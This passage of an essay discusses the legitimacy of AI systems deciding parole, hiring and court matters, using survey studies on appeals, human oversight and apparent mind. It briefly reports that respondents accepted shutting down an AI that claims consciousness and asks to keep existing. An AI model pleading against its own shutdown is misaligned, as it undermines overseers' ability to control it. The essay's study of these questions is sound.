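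A parole program might give prisoners from mostly Black neighbourhoods worse scores than their records justify, and the public might still be happy to let it decide because they know only that it is fast and has a good overall record. The program would have perceived legitimacy, but a prisoner it treated unfairly would have good reason to deny that it was entitled to keep him locked up.

Now imagine a parole program that a legislature approved after public hearings. Independent testers found no such bias in it, and any prisoner it refuses gets written reasons and a new hearing before a human panel. Many people might still object to a machine deciding parole, as Bigman and Gray's participants did. If authorisation, fair treatment and a chance to challenge the decision are enough for normative legitimacy, this program is legitimate even without the public's approval.

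Those conditions may not be enough. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes the legitimacy of an outcome from that of the procedure behind it and that of the structure that determines who sets a system's goals. For example, a hiring program might recommend equal proportions of each group but give applicants no way to correct a mistake and give disabled people no say in its development. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) points out that much research on fair algorithms proposes statistical tests without asking whether anyone should have the power to make the decisions.

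Acceptance still matters. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that cooperation and lasting policies depend on whether people recognise power as rightful. In a democracy, public consent may also help give an institution the right to decide. But consent counts for more when people know what they are consenting to, and the public in the first example does not know.

### What people think when they know more

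In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) tested how such knowledge affects perceived legitimacy. In nine surveys run before ChatGPT's release, about 4,200 US participants read short descriptions of companies' decisions about online adverts, music, video removal, hiring and insurance claims. They used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate. The descriptions varied in whether the result was good for the person affected, whether race or the day of the week had influenced it, and what safeguards the company had.

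| Algorithm's decision | No safeguard mentioned | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33 | 36 |
| Bad outcome | −4 | 18 |
| Good outcome, partly based on race | −34 | −25 |
| Bad outcome, partly based on race | −44 | −33 |

People thought a decision that used race and helped someone was less legitimate than one that hurt someone without using race. Perceived legitimacy therefore responds to facts that matter for normative legitimacy, but a company is unlikely to announce that its program uses race.

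The 22-point gain from an appeal after a bad outcome comes from comparing people in separate surveys, so it may be too large. In the survey that varied both outcomes and safeguards, an appeal raised ratings across good and bad outcomes by an average of about 8 points, compared with just telling people that a program had decided. In the same survey, hiring a professional to oversee the program made no detectable difference, and assessing the program's impact lowered ratings by about 5 points.

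Whether a human or a program made the decision also seems to have mattered little. In two surveys that varied the outcomes and the use of race in the same way, ratings averaged −17 for human decisions and −21 for the program's. Bigman and Gray found much larger gaps, perhaps because the decisions they studied were about life, death and prison. Another possible reason is that Martin and Waldman's participants rated the decision itself, not who should make it.

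### Who decides, and what people can do about it

Job seekers care a great deal about who decides. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems whose features varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a system.

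| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| AI wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
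| An independent body checks for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued having a human decide about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. This is consistent with Martin and Waldman's result for oversight, because a professional who oversees a program may never decide a case.

Applicants valued an appeal about as much when the system made many mistakes as when it made few, even though more mistakes would give an appeal more to correct. Wang and colleagues think people may value an appeal partly because offering one treats them with respect. Applicants may also have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that errs so often, since the descriptions didn't cover how well appeals worked. Either way, a company might win approval by offering an appeal that rarely changes a decision.

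People may also use a system they don't consider legitimate. On five-point scales, participants' belief in the legitimacy of AI hiring averaged 2.85, but their intention to apply to employers that use it averaged 3.24. Someone who needs a job may have little choice, so many applications don't prove that applicants accept AI hiring.

In court, the effect of AI on perceived legitimacy is smaller. For *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) had 1,800 US adults read about a judge deciding bail or a sentence. Legitimacy averaged 3.32 out of 5 when the judge relied on expertise alone, 3.24 when the judge also consulted an AI and 3.14 when the judge relied fully on the AI. The drops from expertise alone are about 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. The true effect may be larger, because most of the questions used to measure legitimacy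 were about judges in general. Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings than White or Hispanic participants, but this difference did not reliably depend on whether the judge used AI.

People may welcome AI in government and still feel that they are losing control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), 1,198 people in the UK read about tax, welfare and bail decisions. Reading about AI's benefits, rather than about human officials, raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised the sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5. When people also read that AI decisions are hard to challenge, the sense of losing control reached 5.36, and trust fell below its level for human officials. However, nobody read that human officials' decisions are hard to challenge, so people may have been reacting to the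 lack of recourse rather than to AI itself.

Patients may care more about whether an AI works than about how autonomous it is. For *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,030 people in Germany about AI systems in hospitals. The AI's reliability explained up to 10.5% of the variation in their attitudes, its transparency up to 4% and its autonomy up to 1.3%. In an earlier Danish study that Kühne and colleagues describe, the most important factor in choosing a hospital was whether doctors kept ultimate responsibility. Both results could be right, because a doctor can take responsibility for a diagnosis that an AI made largely on its own.

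### Acceptance of 100 uses of AI

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) compared 100 uses of AI to find out why people accept some and not others. The 589 US participants each judged 12 uses. They marked whether each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7.

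| Use of AI | Acceptability | Called it risky | Said it reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 72% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 67% |
| Hiring without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 68% |
| Deciding who is eligible for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 60% |
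| Prioritising emergency patients | 3.75 | 68% | 46% |

The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability across the 100 uses. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. For uses by organisations, the equation is:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

The equation uses the share of people who ticked each quality. For criminal sentencing, shares of 0.91, 0.20, 0.39, 0.50 and 0.62 give a predicted rating of 1.83, close to the actual 1.85. If nobody thought AI sentencing reduced accountability, the prediction would rise only to 2.44. So even if the equation describes causes, better accountability alone would not make people accept an AI that sentences criminals. For personal uses, such as dating or managing money, reduced accountability had no reliable effect.

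The 91.4% may be too high because the same people ticked the qualities and rated acceptability, and someone who dislikes a use may tick everything bad about it. To correct for this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the ticks from people who accepted each use and those who rejected it. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation, still a large share. The study did not measure how much mind people saw in the AI.

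People who were more familiar with AI also found it somewhat more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22). This could be because using AI makes people accept it, or because people who accept it use it more. If use leads to acceptance, AI's moral decisions may seem more legitimate simply because AI becomes common, even though a biased parole program would be no fairer than before.

### Must a moral decision-maker be able to feel?

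Someone could approve of every safeguard and still think a program has no right to keep a person in prison. A participant in Fine and colleagues' study wrote that AI "can't determine any human side of any case". On this view, a moral decision-maker must be able to feel what is at stake, understand the reasons on each side and answer for the choice.

Feeling might matter because it improves decisions. An official who can imagine what another year in prison is like may take more care over a doubtful case. But sympathy can also lead a decision-maker away from the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. How sympathetic the defendant seemed was legally irrelevant, but it swayed the judges. GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent. Whether GPT-4o was the better judge depends partly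 on whether judges should show mercy that the law doesn't provide for. Parole decisions also leave more to judgment than an appeal governed by precedent.

Feeling might instead matter in itself, if a prisoner is owed a decision by someone who knows what it means to lose one's freedom. This view is hard to apply consistently, since courts don't overturn a correct ruling because the judge felt nothing. A defender could answer that even an unfeeling judge lives under the same laws and could one day be in the prisoner's place. That is a reason to value human judges, but it may not justify keeping one who makes more mistakes than an AI would.

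Understanding is harder to do without, because a prisoner may raise something nobody foresaw, such as having broken a rule to get help for a dying cellmate, and the decision-maker has to see why it matters. But a parole service can test whether a program responds well to such facts without settling whether it understands them.

The most persuasive part of the argument is that someone must answer for the decision, because a prisoner who is wrongly refused needs an explanation and a remedy. Abiri's proposals suggest how an institution could provide both even if the decision-maker has no feelings. It could publish stable rules for the system, explain serious decisions in plain letters, and offer an impartial review that can correct both the outcome and the rule behind it. Courts already work partly like this, since an appeal court can correct a judge's mistake whether or not the judge feels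 sorry.

This reply fails if the review is only nominal. Wang and colleagues point out that reviewers may defer to the recommendation they are meant to check, and a nominal supervisor may also take the blame. A low rate of overturned decisions could mean that the program is good or that nobody is checking its decisions carefully. An institution could find out by secretly adding cases with known errors to the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

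Even a thorough review doesn't show that an institution should have the power it is using. Abiri's example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts much as a court would. Such a board can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify the company governing so much public speech.

### Should designers make an AI seem to have a mind?

A parole service that wants more acceptance of its program could improve its reviews or give the program a warmer voice. The voice would be cheaper, but it might not increase acceptance, as with Bigman and Gray's medical computer. If it did, prisoners would be happier with a program that made the same mistakes. The voice might also lead people to blame the program more, as a name and hobbies did in Joo's experiments, without giving prisoners anyone who could correct those mistakes.

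A decision can be made to seem more legitimate without being changed. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports an experiment in which 181 people were shown policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. Using an interactive display of other people's predicted support and the personal stories behind their views made the decisions seem more legitimate. The experiment didn't test apparent mind, and the display gave people a relevant reason to be more accepting, since they learned why others disagreed with them. A parole program that claimed to have agonised over a prisoner's file would give him a false reason to accept its decision. Designers could ask whether people would still accept a decision after learning how the program had persuaded them.

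A friendly, clear message can help a prisoner understand a refusal and find out how to appeal, without pretending that the program has feelings. But a sympathetic manner might make prisoners feel that someone has listened to them, so fewer would appeal and more mistakes would stand. Researchers could test this by giving people the same mistaken refusal in either a neutral or a caring tone and comparing how many challenge it.

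People may also give an AI that seems to have a mind more courtesy than authority. Eriksson and colleagues' participants found it highly acceptable to thank an AI assistant (6.01 out of 7). They also found it acceptable for an organisation to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing (5.24).

### A parole program that decides, advises or allows appeals

A program that decides parole alone would probably be seen as the least legitimate, judging from the score of 1.85 for criminal sentencing without human review. It could apply the same rules to every prisoner, which is an advantage if the rules are good, but with bad rules it would repeat the same mistake in every similar case, and prisoners would have no person to appeal to.

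People are more willing to accept a program that only advises, but many still object. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a 2018 Pew survey found that 42% of Americans considered automated risk scores for parole acceptable and 56% did not. The official who receives the score can notice what it leaves out, and *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations can make people's parole decisions fairer. But an official with sixty files to clear in a day may sign whatever the program recommends, in which case the program is in practice making decisions that the public believes a human makes.

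A right of appeal lets officials concentrate on cases where a prisoner thinks something has gone wrong. It could therefore catch more mistakes than a quick look at every file, provided that prisoners know about it, get help with it and face a reviewer who can overrule the program. But prisoners released by mistake won't appeal, and anyone they later attack will have had no chance to challenge the release. If developers retrain the program only on refusals that reviewers overturn, it may also become steadily more lenient. To catch mistaken releases, officials would have to review some releases before they take effect.
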